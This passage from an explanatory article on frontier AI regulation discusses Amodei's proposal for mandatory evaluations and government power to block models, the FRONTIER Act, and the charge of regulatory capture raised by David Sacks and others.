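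The framework is somewhat less voluntary than it sounds. According to Lawfare's article, the Commerce Department used export controls in the same month as the order to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but no published standard lets companies or outside experts predict when it will.

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

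Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require developers to provide explanations and let the government reject them. It builds on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which already called for developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a commentary on the technology industry, the newer plan would require developers to assess frontier models from the start of training or internal use, disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release.

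Like bank examiners, evaluators inside the laboratories would check that safety practices work as the company describes. This would address some of the problems with reviewers, particularly if the government chose the evaluators and decided their scope. Amodei also wants a defined procedure for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions, and says that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, but Parekh notes that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

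A separate bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create oversight outside the laboratories. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the bill would also create a market for independent verification, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That might relieve the shortage of reviewers, but it would not by itself make them independent. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, the market would reproduce the incentives that already worry critics.

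David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the related suspicion that the companies want regulation to strengthen their position and keep out new competitors.

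Regulation could favour large AI developers in several ways. A $5 million audit would be a minor expense for Anthropic but might ruin a start-up. Most experts on frontier safety work for the large developers, so a new agency would probably hire many of its staff from them and adopt their ideas of good practice. Amodei also now prefers limits based on a model's capabilities and safeguards to limits on computing power, a preference that would suit a company with a lot of computing power. Parekh's more favourable reason for this preference is that limits based on capabilities and safeguards reward companies for making their models safer.

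On the other hand, the government could use these powers to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be a large concession to make just to hinder start-ups. A law could also exempt small companies, as SB 53 largely does, and any company able to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. As the payoff example shows, a company may want a common rule simply because acting alone would put it at too great a disadvantage. Anthropic could have this motive and also want to hinder competitors.

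In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is leading the race. That objection is a reason for public officials to write the rules and choose the evaluators. Sacks reaches a very different conclusion. He told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic", and the network's headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, gives his view of who should be responsible. Leaving safety to the developers would avoid a regulator controlled by the industry, but it would also let each company decide what outsiders may know.
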